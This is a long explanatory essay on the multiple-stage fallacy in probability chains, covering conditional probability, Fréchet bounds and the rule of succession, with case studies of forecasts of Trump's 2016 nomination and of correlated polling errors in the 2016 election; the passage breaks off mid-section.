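# The multiple-stage fallacy: how chains of probabilities come out too low

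## What is the multiple-stage fallacy?

People often estimate the chance of an outcome by listing the steps it needs, giving each step a probability and multiplying the probabilities. Suppose a traveller must take three trains to reach a noon meeting. She gives each train an 80 percent chance of running on time and multiplies 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 to get about a 51 percent chance of making the meeting. If she actually arrives on time about two-thirds of the time, her estimate is too low even though she multiplied correctly.

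A chain is a list of steps with a probability for each and their product at the end. The multiple-stage fallacy is the error of reaching a misleadingly low probability by multiplying poorly judged probabilities for many steps. The error comes from the numbers being multiplied, or from the belief that the outcome needs every step. It matters most for questions that nobody can check against a long record, such as whether an untried technology will work or whether an outsider will win an election, because the forecaster may have little besides the chain to go on.

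### Marginal, conditional and joint probability

The traveller's 80 percent is a marginal probability, which is the probability of a step whatever happens at the other steps. A conditional probability is the probability of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. The joint probability is the probability that all the steps happen, which is what a chain should produce.

For two events A and B, the conditional probability of B given A is the joint probability divided by the probability of A:

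P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

From this definition comes an identity that mathematicians call the chain rule. For three steps it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The equation follows from writing each conditional probability as a fraction. The right-hand side becomes P(A) × [P(A and B) / P(A)] × [P(A and B and C) / P(A and B)], and everything cancels except P(A and B and C). The steps do not have to be independent, or even follow one another in time. The same derivation works for any number of steps, as long as no denominator is zero.

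Suppose the traveller recorded 100 mornings. Each train, taken alone, was on time on 80 of them. But on the 80 mornings when the first train was on time, the second was on time 72 times, and on those 72 mornings the third was on time 68 times. The conditional probabilities are therefore 0.80, 72/80 = 0.90 and 68/72 ≈ 0.94. Their product is 0.68, which matches the 68 mornings out of 100 when all three trains were on time. Multiplying the marginal probabilities gives 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 0.51.

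The gap comes from positive dependence, which means that the success of one step makes the success of another more likely. All three trains run through the same weather and past the same signals, so a morning that is good for one tends to be good for the others. If one train being on time made the next more likely to be late, multiplying the marginal probabilities would give too high a number instead.

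### Where the name comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI, named the fallacy in a Facebook post in March 2016. He was responding to an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination by multiplying six steps at 50 percent each. Yudkowsky had previously called the error the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", but changed the name after a reader pointed out that it was a poor one. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging "A and B" more probable than A alone, when each added condition can only lower a probability. Yudkowsky complained that people who have read about this fallacy then take an arbitrary event, split it into apparent stages and cite the conjunction fallacy to make the event look very unlikely.

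The complaint is older than the post. Yudkowsky made it in the comments under his *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), where "FAI" means friendly AI, or AI whose goals are good for humanity. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that Yudkowsky's worry about economic growth rested on five claims. Christiano gave none of them a probability above one half, and all of them together less than 1 percent. (Five halves multiply to about 3 percent, so he must have put at least one of the claims, given the others, below one half.) Yudkowsky answered that this treatment can make any event look improbable, including events that have already happened. Someone could have listed many things that allegedly had to happen before a moon landing, and some of them would have looked plausible but turned out to be unnecessary.

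Christiano did not accept that this was a fallacy. He replied that most events that happened were unlikely beforehand, just as every winning lottery number was unlikely before the draw. He was right that an event's occurrence does not prove that a low forecast was wrong, but the fact that surprises happen does not make the forecast right. A forecast is right if it matches the probability that the evidence supported at the time. Forecasters can calculate that probability exactly for a lottery, but not for a moon landing.

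Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, later adapted the Facebook post into a more encyclopedic article. *Multiple stage fallacy* is worded more cautiously than the post, with a "purported" fallacy and an "alleged" problem, but it keeps Yudkowsky's list of component errors and quotes his verdict that the whole approach is "a doomed methodology".

### The component errors

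The first mistake Yudkowsky lists is using marginal probabilities instead of conditional ones. To judge a late step properly, a forecaster has to imagine that every earlier step succeeded. Forecasters can easily rely instead on their present view of the world, in which those successes are still in doubt. The traveller did this when she gave her third train an 80 percent chance without considering what the morning would be like if the first two had run well.

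Knowing the rule may not be enough to avoid the mistake. Yudkowsky suspected that people revise their beliefs much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see it happen. An outsider who wins four contests in a row presumably does so for a reason that also affects the fifth. Someone who only imagines the four wins doesn't have that reason in mind, and tends not to change their estimate for the fifth.

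Yudkowsky offered this as a puzzle, without evidence, but an earlier experiment gives it some support. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, asked 60 Princeton undergraduates about Bill Clinton's results in swing states in the 1992 presidential election. One group of 20 watched the experimenter look up whether Clinton had won a particular state, then estimated the chance of the same result in a second state. Another 20 made the same estimate while only supposing the first result. A control group of 20 heard nothing about a first state. The estimates averaged 0.64 among the students who learned the result, 0.53 among those who supposed it, and 0.51 in the control group. The difference between the last two averages was small enough to be chance. The students who learned the result were also closer to the truth, since the two states had gone the same way in 60 percent of the pairs.

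In two further experiments with decks of cards, however, Zhao and colleagues found that learning and supposing led to almost the same average estimates, although the learners were again more accurate. None of the students had to judge a chain, since they supposed only one thing at a time. Still, a shortfall as large as the one in the election experiment would compound quickly over a chain. Four steps at 0.53 multiply to about 0.08, and four steps at 0.64 to about 0.17.

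A chain can also give too low a probability when every conditional probability in it is right. The chain rule gives the probability that all the listed steps happen, but the outcome may also have an alternative route, a way to happen even if a listed step fails. Suppose that on a quarter of the 32 mornings when some train runs late, the traveller takes a taxi and reaches her meeting on time anyway. Her chance of arriving on time is then 0.68 + 0.08 = 0.76. Yudkowsky thinks that people who build chains often forget alternative routes.

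People also tend to give middling probabilities. Ten steps at 0.8 multiply to 0.11, and twenty steps to 0.01. For ten steps to yield a final probability of 0.9, they would have to average about 0.99 each, and few people are comfortable writing 0.99 ten times. Yudkowsky considers the danger greatest for people who have read about overconfidence. They have learned that events people call 90 percent likely tend to happen less often than that, so they avoid the high probabilities that a long chain may need. Even if a sceptic asks readers for their own probability at each step, the product will still come out small.

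Even an estimate of 99 percent for each stage can be too low. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, imagines someone who asks whether humanity will survive a century of superintelligent AI and treats each year as a separate stage. This person knows nothing in particular about a year as distant as 2093, and 99 percent feels like a reasonable guess for surviving it. A hundred such guesses multiply to 0.37, which leaves a 63 percent chance that AI kills everyone. The forecaster reaches this alarming conclusion by using a round number a hundred times, without learning anything about AI. Here the chain makes survival look unlikely, so the same error can support alarmist conclusions as well as sceptical ones.

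The last item on Yudkowsky's list is that someone who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more steps. Splitting a step in two should not change the product, so a step with probability 0.8 might become one of 0.89 followed by one of 0.90. But if both halves get the old 0.8, the product falls to 0.64. The temptation may be real for people in general, but it is a poor argument against any particular chain, because a long list may reflect a careful author. Yudkowsky's post singled out a long chain by the blogger Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if his number had come out higher.

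### A list of mistakes or a case against chains?

Yudkowsky believes both that people who multiply step probabilities commonly make these mistakes and that nobody should use chains at all. The name "multiple-stage fallacy" does not distinguish these views, but one can accept the first without the second. His 2016 post ends with the advice never to reason in this style. In *Hero Licensing* (2017), a dialogue he had largely written in 2014, he also rejected the obvious repair of nudging the step probabilities upward to offset the bias. He thought the procedure would still not produce good estimates.

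One commenter under a repost of the 2016 piece asked whether the name referred to breaking an event into stages or to making the errors on the list. A critic could dismiss any chain of probabilities without checking it if using stages were itself the fallacy. If the fallacy is making the errors, the critic has to find the step with the wrong number, or the route to the event that the chain leaves out, and say how to correct it.

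Simple arithmetic shows that these mistakes are possible, but how often people make them is much less clear. Yudkowsky gave two examples, Silver's forecast and Kaufman's chain, and Kaufman denied having made the errors. Kaufman did concede that a chain can make people think something is much less likely than it is, and that it is very hard to imagine several successes and absorb what they would imply. He counted this difficulty as a reason to take such predictions less seriously. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees with Yudkowsky that the error makes estimates too low, and attributes it mainly to people underestimating how much the steps depend on each other. But its author had not seen good evidence that chains come out too low in practice, and noted that even very good forecasters use them by default.

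The advice never to use chains is controversial, and it needs more support than a list of possible mistakes. Because the chain rule is an identity, a chain with correct conditional probabilities and no missing routes gives the correct answer. Rejecting the method altogether would require showing that people cannot estimate these probabilities well enough, and that they would be more accurate with a direct estimate, a single probability for the whole outcome. Kaufman disagrees with the advice. He argues that someone facing a large and uncertain question has little to go on, and that working through the steps at least makes them think about what has to go right. Harms accuses a fellow writer of making all the main errors in a chain about AI catastrophe, but still agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes good.

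## How much can dependence between steps change the answer?

Each of the traveller's three trains ran on time on 80 mornings out of 100, and all three ran on time on 68. The 68 can't be worked out from the three 80s, which show only that each train was late on 20 mornings. If all three trains had been late on the same 20 mornings, the other 80 would have had no late train. If no two trains had been late on the same morning, 60 mornings would have had a late train, leaving 40 without one. Given only those three probabilities, the chance that all three trains run on time could therefore be anything from 40 to 80 percent. Multiplying the probabilities gives 51 percent, which is right if the trains run independently.

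### The Fréchet bounds

The same reasoning works for any number of steps. The joint probability can't be higher than the probability of the least likely step, because that step has to happen too. It is lowest when the failures never overlap, since every failure then spoils a different case. The chance that some step fails is then the sum of the separate chances of failure, up to a maximum of 1. For n steps with marginal probabilities p₁ to pₙ, this gives:

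max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ joint probability ≤ smallest of p₁, …, pₙ

Maurice Fréchet derived these limits, called the Fréchet bounds, in 1935 from ideas in George Boole's work of 1854. Salako (2025) explains in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* that they are the best possible limits for someone who knows only the marginal probabilities. Some pattern of dependence reaches each end of the range.

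Dependence can change the answer most in long chains of middling probabilities. For six steps at 50 percent, the joint probability can be anywhere from 0 to 50 percent, and independence gives 1.6 percent. For six steps at 90 percent, the range is 40 to 90 percent, and independence gives 53 percent. A forecaster who wrongly assumes independence could therefore be too low by a factor of 32 in the first case, but only 1.7 in the second.

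The range is so wide because the six marginal probabilities are only a small part of a complete forecast. Six steps that can each succeed or fail have 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of results, and a complete forecast needs a probability for each one. Even knowing how each pair of steps is related isn't enough to determine the probability that all six happen. For example, with three fair coins, three of the steps could be that the first, second and third coins land heads, and the other three could be that the first and second coins match, the first and third match, and the second and third match. Each step has a probability of 50 percent, and learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of any other. But all six happen whenever all three coins land heads, which has a probability of 12.5 percent, eight times the product of the marginal probabilities.

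Knowing that every pair of steps is independent helps more when the probabilities are higher. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, derived a formula for the lowest joint probability of pairwise independent events. For six steps at 90 percent each, it gives 45 percent, compared with the Fréchet limit of 40 percent.

People who sell parlays, which are bets that pay only if several events all happen, have to deal with this problem. In *ParlayMarket*, Rana, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) consider a dealer who prices a parlay by multiplying the prices of the separate bets. If two events each have a probability of 50 percent and nearly always happen together, the dealer charges 25 cents for a parlay worth almost 50 cents. Traders can keep buying it at a profit, because a dealer who always multiplies never learns that the events are linked.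 Rana and colleagues also looked at Kalshi, an American prediction market where dealers quote their own prices for parlays. They found quotes that broke the upper Fréchet bound, which means that a parlay cost more than one of the bets in it.

A forecaster could also estimate the joint probability directly instead of multiplying, then use the bounds to check the estimate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, ran checks of this kind on AI models, including the Fréchet bounds for two events and the chain rule for three. Models whose conditional probabilities were more consistent also tended to forecast more accurately, with a correlation above 0.9. But passing the check is weak evidence that any single estimate is accurate. For six steps at 50 percent each, joint probabilities of 2, 14 and 45 percent would all pass.

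Direct estimates of joint events can also introduce new inconsistencies. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked AI models for probabilities of stock returns and measured inconsistency as the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the answers. When they added questions about two stocks together to questions about each stock alone, the guaranteed profit against one model, GPT-OSS-120B, rose by about a quarter of a cent per dollar staked. This rise is weak evidence by itself, because extra questions can only help the bettor. But they also compared sets with the same number of questions, and the answers were less consistent when the events had more logical connections.

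### Six steps with one unknown success rate

To get a single number instead of a range, a forecaster has to assume something about how the steps are linked. The simplest assumption is a shared factor, one unobserved condition that affects every step. Suppose a tennis player joins a club where nobody has seen her play, and she has to win six matches in a row against similar opponents. She has a fixed chance r of winning each match, but the club knows nothing about r, so it considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

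If the club knew r, the chance of six wins would be r⁶. Since it doesn't, it has to average r⁶ over all the possible values:

∫₀¹ r⁶ dr = 1/7 ≈ 14 percent

You can also get this result without calculus by picking seven random numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the player's success rate, r, and each of the others belongs to one of the six matches. She wins a match if its number is below r, which happens with probability r. She wins all six exactly when r is the largest of the seven numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability is 1/7.

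Each match, taken alone, has a 50 percent chance of being a win. Multiplying these marginal probabilities gives 1/64, or 1.6 percent, which is about nine times too low.

The same argument with fewer numbers gives a probability of 1/(k + 1) for winning the first k matches. Dividing the probability of k + 1 wins by the probability of k wins gives the conditional probability of the next win:

[1/(k + 2)] / [1/(k + 1)] = (k + 1)/(k + 2)

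| Match | Chance of winning it after winning all the earlier ones | Chance of winning every match so far | The same chance if the matches were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 (50%) | 50% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 (33%) | 25% |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 (25%) | 12.5% |
| 4 | 4/5 | 1/5 (20%) | 6.3% |
| 5 | 5/6 | 1/6 (17%) | 3.1% |
| 6 | 6/7 | 1/7 (14%) | 1.6% |

The player's conditional probabilities rise because each win is evidence that she was good all along, not because she improves from match to match. The formula is a case of the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century.

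After four wins, her chance of winning the last two matches is 5/6 × 6/7 = 5/7, or about 71 percent. A club member who still treated each match as a coin toss would put it at 25 percent. Trump's chances rose in much the same way. According to Arbital, prediction markets gave him a 75 percent chance of the nomination in late March 2016, when he had passed the first four of Silver's six stages. The two figures are this close partly by luck, because traders could follow the polls and count delegates, while the tennis club knows only that she has won four matches.

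The result depends heavily on the assumption that every rate is equally likely. Laplace used his rule to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, but added that the chance is far greater for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons. A forecaster who knows something about the steps should likewise start from a different spread of rates. If the club were sure that the player's rate lay between 0.4 and 0.6, with every value in that range equally likely, her chance of six wins would be 1.9 percent. If the range were 0.25 to 0.75, the chance would be 3.8 percent. If her rate were equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, it would be 27 percent. In all three cases, her chance of winning any one match, taken alone, is still 50 percent.

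The correction is smaller when the probabilities are high. Suppose the club started with no idea of the player's win rate and has now watched her win eight matches in a row. The rule of succession gives her a 9/10 chance of winning the next match and a 9/15 chance, or 60 percent, of winning all of the next six. Multiplying six marginal probabilities of 90 percent gives 53 percent, which is only about seven percentage points too low.

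The most extreme case is a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with each colour equally likely. The chance that the first 100 beans out of the jar are all blue is 1/3, because if the first bean is blue, so are all the others. Multiplying 1/3 by itself 100 times would give about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The joint probability equals the upper Fréchet bound however many beans you take.

### Why an uncertain rate raises the joint probability

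Suppose the player's rate is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chances. Her average rate is 0.5, which would give her a 0.5⁶, or 1.6 percent, chance of winning all six matches. A rate of 0.2 lowers that chance to almost zero, a drop of less than 1.6 percentage points. A rate of 0.8 raises it to 26 percent, a gain of almost 25 points. The average of the two cases is 13 percent.

The same thing happens with any spread of rates. For two or more steps, the average of rⁿ is at least as large as the nth power of the average r, and the two are equal only if there is no uncertainty about r. (This is a case of Jensen's inequality.) For two steps, the difference is the variance of r, the usual measure of how spread out the possible rates are. When every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the variance is 1/12, so the average of r² is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, as in the second row of the table.

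The relative error grows quickly with the number of steps. With 20 matches and every win rate equally likely, the player has a 1/21 chance, or almost 5 percent, of winning them all. Multiplying 20 marginal probabilities of 50 percent gives about one in a million.

Out of six matches, the club should expect the player to win three on average, just as it would if it knew her rate was 0.5. But its uncertainty about her rate makes the possible results much more spread out. When every rate is equally likely, so is every number of wins from zero to six. A chain estimates the probability at one end of this spread, where every step succeeds, so ignoring the shared rate makes the answer too low. More elaborate models can use several shared factors, often with bell-shaped distributions, and simulate the steps together.

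### Steps that compete with one another

Dependence can also make the product of the marginal probabilities too high. Suppose a foundation will fund exactly three of six proposals from the same laboratory, chosen at random. Each proposal has a 50 percent chance, but every success leaves fewer grants for the rest. If the first proposal is funded, the second has a 2/5 chance. If both are funded, the third has a 1/4 chance, and after three successes the fourth has no chance. A project that needs the first two proposals therefore has a 20 percent chance, while multiplying the marginal probabilities gives 25 percent. A project that needs the first three has a 5 percent chance instead of 12.5 percent. A project that needs all six is impossible, but the product is still 1.6 percent.

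The effect of dependence is clearest when outcomes exclude each other. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who thinks the Democratic and Republican parties each have a 60 percent chance of winning the same presidential election. Multiplying gives a 36 percent chance that both win, even though only one can. The forecast itself is also wrong, because by the lower Fréchet bound, two events that each have a 60 percent chance must have at least a 20 percent chance of both happening.

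Real chains can contain both kinds of dependence. A company that has to finish two difficult projects may have good managers, who help with both, but only one team of engineers, who can't work on both at once. A forecaster has to decide which matters more. Rana and colleagues point out that a dealer has the same problem with two events whose relation is unknown, since no price is right both when the events go together and when they compete. Raising every chain's answer by a standard amount would make the estimate worse whenever the steps compete.

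### When is a correction due?

If the numbers in a chain are correct conditional probabilities, they already include the dependence between steps, so their product is exact. A club member who multiplies the conditional probabilities 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 and 6/7 gets the right answer, about 14 percent. If another member has heard of the multiple-stage fallacy and doubles that to be safe, she counts the dependence twice.

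The product of marginal probabilities needs correcting when the steps are not independent. The forecaster can't tell from the probabilities alone whether the product is too low, too high or correct. If six steps at 50 percent are tosses of a coin known to be fair, the product of 1.6 percent is correct. If they are the tennis player's six matches, 1.6 percent is much too low, and if they are the laboratory's six proposals, it is too high.

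A forecaster can tell these cases apart by asking at each step whether learning that all the earlier steps succeeded would change the estimate. It wouldn't for the fair coin, but for the tennis player it should raise the estimate for the sixth match from 50 to 86 percent.

The forecaster also has to adjust each estimate by enough to account for the earlier steps. Suppose a club member understands that wins are evidence of skill, but for each match she moves only halfway from 50 percent to the correct conditional probability. Her estimates rise from 50 percent for the first match to 68 percent for the sixth, and their product is about 5 percent, while the correct answer is 14 percent.

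## What went wrong in the 2015 forecast of Trump's nomination?

American parties choose their presidential candidates through months of state contests, which award delegates to a national convention. In 2016 a Republican needed 1,237 delegates to win on the convention's first ballot. In August 2015, six months before the first contest, Nate Silver published "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom" on FiveThirtyEight, his data-journalism site. As Arbital lists them, the stages were the free-for-all of the early campaign, a period of heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the convention. Silver gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance of surviving each stage. He multiplied the six chances to get 1.6 percent, which he rounded to 2 percent.

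Most people who followed politics for a living also thought Trump would lose, so a forecaster could arrive at a very low number without using six stages. Cook Political Report, an election newsletter, wrote that summer that few if any experienced Republican professionals or political reporters believed he could win. On a 5 August podcast quoted by Gizmodo, Silver put Trump's chances at 2 percent, Katherine Miller of BuzzFeed said 0, and Silver's colleague Harry Enten said minus 10.

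Betting odds implied that Trump's chance was about five times Silver's figure. The Washington Times (2015) reported that on 6 August the betting site Bovada offered odds of 7 to 1 against Trump, which corresponds to a 12.5 percent chance. Bookmakers build a profit into their odds, so the implied chances of the nine candidates in that report add up to about 119 percent. Scaling them down to total 100 percent leaves Trump with 10.5 percent, and including the candidates missing from the report would lower this slightly.

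### Silver's later figures

Silver raised his estimate to 5 percent in September, 6 percent in November, about 7 percent in early December and 12 or 13 percent in early January, according to his own list, quoted in Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong*. The January figure is higher than the chain allows. Iowa had not voted yet, so at least four stages remained, and four stages at 50 percent each multiply to about 6 percent. To get 12.5 percent from four equal stages, each needs a probability of about 59 percent. Silver had apparently raised his estimate of Trump's chances at the later stages, though bettors' estimates had risen much further. In mid-January the betting exchange Betfair had Trump at 34 percent, according to The Week's *Donald Trump is now the betting markets' favorite*.

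After the New Hampshire primary in February, three stages remained. At 50 percent each, Trump's chance of winning the nomination would be 12.5 percent. But around that time, Silver told the economist Tyler Cowen in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Nate Silver on the Supreme Court* that the betting markets were "fairly close to correct". Those markets had at one point put Trump's chance as high as 55 percent.

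Trump became the presumptive nominee in early May. Two weeks later Silver published a self-criticism, "How I Acted Like a Pundit and Screwed Up on Donald Trump", in which he mainly blamed the lack of a statistical model. Morris (2016) reports in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* that the early percentages were only "subjective odds". Silver had not built a model because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 and the data are patchy. Morris adds that a model based on so few races might not have done much better.

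Silver also wrote that 2 or 5 percent had been too low but 10 or 15 percent would have been "entirely appropriate" (quoted in MetaFilter's *We didn’t just get unlucky*, 2016). Part of this range comes from the same rule of succession that the tennis club used. Silver counted six to eight earlier candidates who resembled Trump, all of whom had lost. If every success rate is equally likely at the start, the next such candidate has a 1/8 chance after six failures, or a 1/10 chance after eight.

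Sam Wang, a Princeton neuroscientist who also forecasts elections, objected to the new number in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016). He argued that the choice of a starting assumption is partly a matter of taste, so "10–12%" looks more rigorous than it is. The revision was also large enough to reduce Silver's embarrassment while staying credible, and Wang doubted that Silver would have made it if Trump had lost. One of Wang's readers pointed out that with about 16 candidates in the race, Silver might have started from 1/16. If he had given that starting point as much weight as 16 past cases, eight failures would have lowered it to 1/24, or about 4 percent. The betting odds of August 2015 are better evidence that 2 percent was too low, because nobody could adjust them afterwards.

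### The chances after four stages

Trump still had two stages to pass in late March, so the chain gives him a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent chance of the nomination. Prediction markets put his chance far higher. Rothschild (2016), in *The prediction markets were right about Tuesday's primaries*, combined prices from several markets and got 80 percent after the contests of 15 March. A week later, Betfair still put it at about 70 percent, according to a comment by Silver quoted in Political Wire (2016).

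Rothschild also split the 80 percent into two parts. Trump had a 64 percent chance of winning on the first ballot. There was a 36 percent chance that the convention would need more ballots, and in that case he still had a 40 to 45 percent chance of winning:

0.64 + 0.36 × 0.44 ≈ 0.80

These numbers don't fit the last two stages of Silver's chain, in which Trump had to win the delegates and then survive an endgame. According to the traders, a candidate with a majority of delegates was almost certain to be nominated, and a candidate without one could still win. Arbital guessed that the market price came from something like an 80 percent chance of getting enough delegates and then a 90 percent chance of getting through the convention. This guess uses higher probabilities than Silver's but still requires Trump to pass both stages, so it leaves out the chance of winning without a majority.

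The convention fight never took place. Trump's last serious rivals withdrew after he won Indiana, and he was the only candidate the delegates formally nominated in July. He received 1,725 votes, according to the official count published by Election Graphs, a delegate-tracking site. Removing the endgame from the chain doubles the product to about 3 percent. Silver had good reason to treat a contested convention as a danger, since the markets put the chance of one at 75 percent in early April. But he was wrong to give Trump even odds at the endgame, because that stage assumed Trump had already accumulated the delegates.

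The gap between the chain and the markets narrowed for a while. *Trump's probability of winning nomination drops* (Athavaley, 2016) reported that Trump's chance of winning the nomination fell from 67 to 44 percent on PredictIt in the last week of March. Good Authority's *Here's what prediction markets think about the Wisconsin results* (2016) reported that Rothschild's combined figure fell to 50 percent after Trump lost Wisconsin on 5 April. Silver thought the markets' figures were still too high, because Trump would probably lose if he didn't win on the first ballot. Only 25 of the 50 percentage points came from a first-ballot win, so a trader who ruled out any other kind of win would have put his chance at 25 percent, just like the chain.

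But by then the fifth stage was well under way and going badly for Trump. The chain's 25 percent applies to the start of that stage, in mid-March, when his chance of winning on the first ballot alone was 64 percent.

### How much can one nomination prove?

Trump's nomination is some evidence against Silver's 2 percent, though it doesn't refute it. A win is six times as likely if the true chance was 12 percent than if it was 2 percent. Someone who was 90 percent confident in the 2 percent figure, and thought the chance was otherwise 12 percent, should be only 60 percent confident in the lower figure after Trump's win.

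The 25 percent is easier to check than the 2 percent, because traders priced the same two stages before anyone knew the result. But the traders were pricing them after Trump had passed the first four stages in one particular way, while the 25 percent in August was an average over all the ways he could have passed them, including barely surviving against a single strong rival. Trump came through as the clear leader, with two opponents splitting the votes against him. Perhaps 25 percent was the right average, and he came out of the first four stages in a better position than average.

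This explanation has limits. Suppose that Trump's chance of nomination after four stages averaged 25 percent over all the ways he could have passed them. Then, if he passed, the probability of his doing so in a way that left him with a chance of 75 percent or more was at most a third, and it was that high only if every other way left him with no chance. If the other ways left him with 15 percent, it was at most a sixth. A run as good as Trump's would therefore have had to be unusual even among candidates who survived four stages. That is possible, but more likely 25 percent was too low, as it would have been for the tennis player after four wins.

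### Was it the chain or the theory about the party?

Silver also relied on *The Party Decides*, a 2008 book in which four political scientists argued that party leaders largely determine who wins the nomination by rallying behind a candidate who is electable and shares the party's positions. Trump had little support from Republican leaders. In *Thoughts on Faulty Priors*, written before any state had voted, Wang (2016) argued that commitment to this theory made it hard for forecasters to accept the polls, which Trump had led for months. After the race, in *Did data journalism lose*, Wang (2016) suspected that FiveThirtyEight's writers had resisted the evidence because they disliked Trump.

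Silver had a different explanation for his overconfidence. Before the 2012 election, he had criticised experts for dismissing another outsider, Herman Cain, who dropped out a month later. Business Insider's *Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump* reports that Silver wrote he had "over-learned" his lesson from this. None of these explanations involves multiplying probabilities.

Silver may also have used the right kind of probability. A candidate can survive a stage only by reaching it, so his 50 percent figures are most naturally read as conditional. He had reason to keep them low, because earlier outsiders such as Pat Buchanan and Rick Santorum had won 20 or 30 percent of the vote and then failed to unite the party behind them. If Trump was a candidate of this type, his early successes were weak evidence that he would survive the later stages. In December Silver was still warning that the hardest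 hurdles lay ahead, according to Business Insider's *We basically got the Republican race wrong*.

By March, Silver considered the assumption that the party would stop Trump "mostly wrong". Darrow (2016), in *Donald Trump's Success Stumps Analytics Whiz Nate Silver*, reports Silver's explanation that the party had been too disorganised to do much early on. The same weakness made it easier for Trump to survive the winnowing, collect delegates and avoid a convention fight. Each stage he survived was therefore evidence that the party couldn't stop him, and a reason to raise the estimates for all the later stages.

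A simple model with invented numbers can separate the two errors. Suppose that in August a forecaster sees a 10 percent chance that the party is too weak to stop Trump. If it is too weak, he has an 80 percent chance of surviving each stage, and otherwise a 47 percent chance. Each stage, taken alone, then has a probability of 50 percent, and multiplying six of these gives Silver's 1.6 percent. A forecaster who allows for the shared factor instead works out the chance of surviving all six stages in each case and averages the results:

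0.1 × 0.8⁶ + 0.9 × 0.47⁶ ≈ 3.6 percent

The second column of the table repeats both calculations for a forecaster who trusts the theory less and puts the chance that the party is too weak at 50 percent.

| | 10% chance that the party is too weak | 50% chance that the party is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the marginal probabilities | 1.6% | 6.5% |
| Allowing for the shared factor | 3.6% | 13.6% |

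In this model, a more accurate view of the party raises the August forecast about fourfold, while allowing for the shared factor only about doubles it. Other numbers would change the relative size of these effects, but a forecaster who was nearly sure that the party would stop Trump would have given him a low chance whether or not they multiplied a chain of probabilities.

The shared factor matters more for the forecast after four stages. A forecaster who started with a 10 percent chance that the party was too weak, and learned from each success, would by then have raised it to 49 percent. Trump's chance of surviving the last two stages would be about 42 percent instead of 25, still far below the 70 to 80 percent in the markets. To match the markets, the forecaster would also have needed more doubt about the party's power from the start.

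## Why did forecasts of the 2016 presidential election disagree so widely?

Before the vote on 8 November 2016, forecasters agreed that Hillary Clinton was the favourite but disagreed about how safe her lead was. FiveThirtyEight's final forecast gave Donald Trump a 29 percent chance. FiveThirtyEight noted after the election that other models tracked by The New York Times had given him 15, 8, 2 and less than 1 percent, while betting markets had put him at 18 percent. The models used almost the same polls. Their forecasts came from explicit calculations, unlike Silver's guesses about the nomination, so the assumptions that separated them are easier to find.

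### From state polls to a probability

The Electoral College chooses the president. States hold its 538 votes roughly in proportion to their populations, and a candidate needs 270 to win. Every state except Maine and Nebraska gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins the statewide vote.

A forecaster first estimates each candidate's share of the vote in each state. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) recommends combining state polls with national polls, each state's past voting relative to the country, and a prediction based on conditions such as economic growth. The forecaster then decides how wrong these estimates could be. A computer draws a random error for each state, adds it to the estimate, finds the winner of the state and counts the electoral votes. It repeats this thousands of times, and a candidate's probability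 of winning is the share of simulated elections in which he or she gets at least 270 electoral votes.

A candidate who trails in most of the close states has to win several of them at once, so the forecast depends on joint probabilities, just as a chain does. The election differs from a chain in that a candidate can reach 270 electoral votes through many combinations of states. A forecaster who draws each state's error separately assumes that those errors are independent.

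### Sampling error and systematic error

Sampling error arises because a poll reaches only some of the voters. In a tied race, a poll of 1,000 people will typically get the lead wrong by about 3 percentage points by chance. These errors are independent from poll to poll, so they tend to cancel out when polls are averaged. For an average of 20 such polls, the typical sampling error is 0.7 points.

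Systematic error pushes many polls in the same direction. If people without college degrees are less likely to answer surveys, and pollsters don't correct for this, their polls will all lean towards the candidate graduates prefer. Averaging the polls doesn't remove this error. If the typical systematic error is 2 points, an average of 20 polls will still typically be off by about 2.1 points, and an average of a thousand polls by about 2. FiveThirtyEight found that national polling averages in the last week of a campaign had missed the result by about 2 points on average, which is more than sampling error could explain.

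In 2016, the polls overstated Clinton's position by 4 points in Michigan and Minnesota, 5 in Pennsylvania, and 6 in Iowa, Ohio and Wisconsin. Gelman and colleagues attribute the Midwestern errors partly to polls that included too many highly educated voters and did not adjust for it. Clinton had led the polls in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and winning those three states would have given her 278 electoral votes and the presidency.

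The national polls missed by about 2 points, which was no worse than usual. Clinton beat her polls in 11 states and the District of Columbia, but almost all of them were safe for her. In California she beat them by more than 5 points, which added to her national vote without winning her any more electoral votes.

### Three states with one polling error

Suppose Trump has a 20 percent chance of winning each of three similar states. If the states are independent, his chance of winning all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent.

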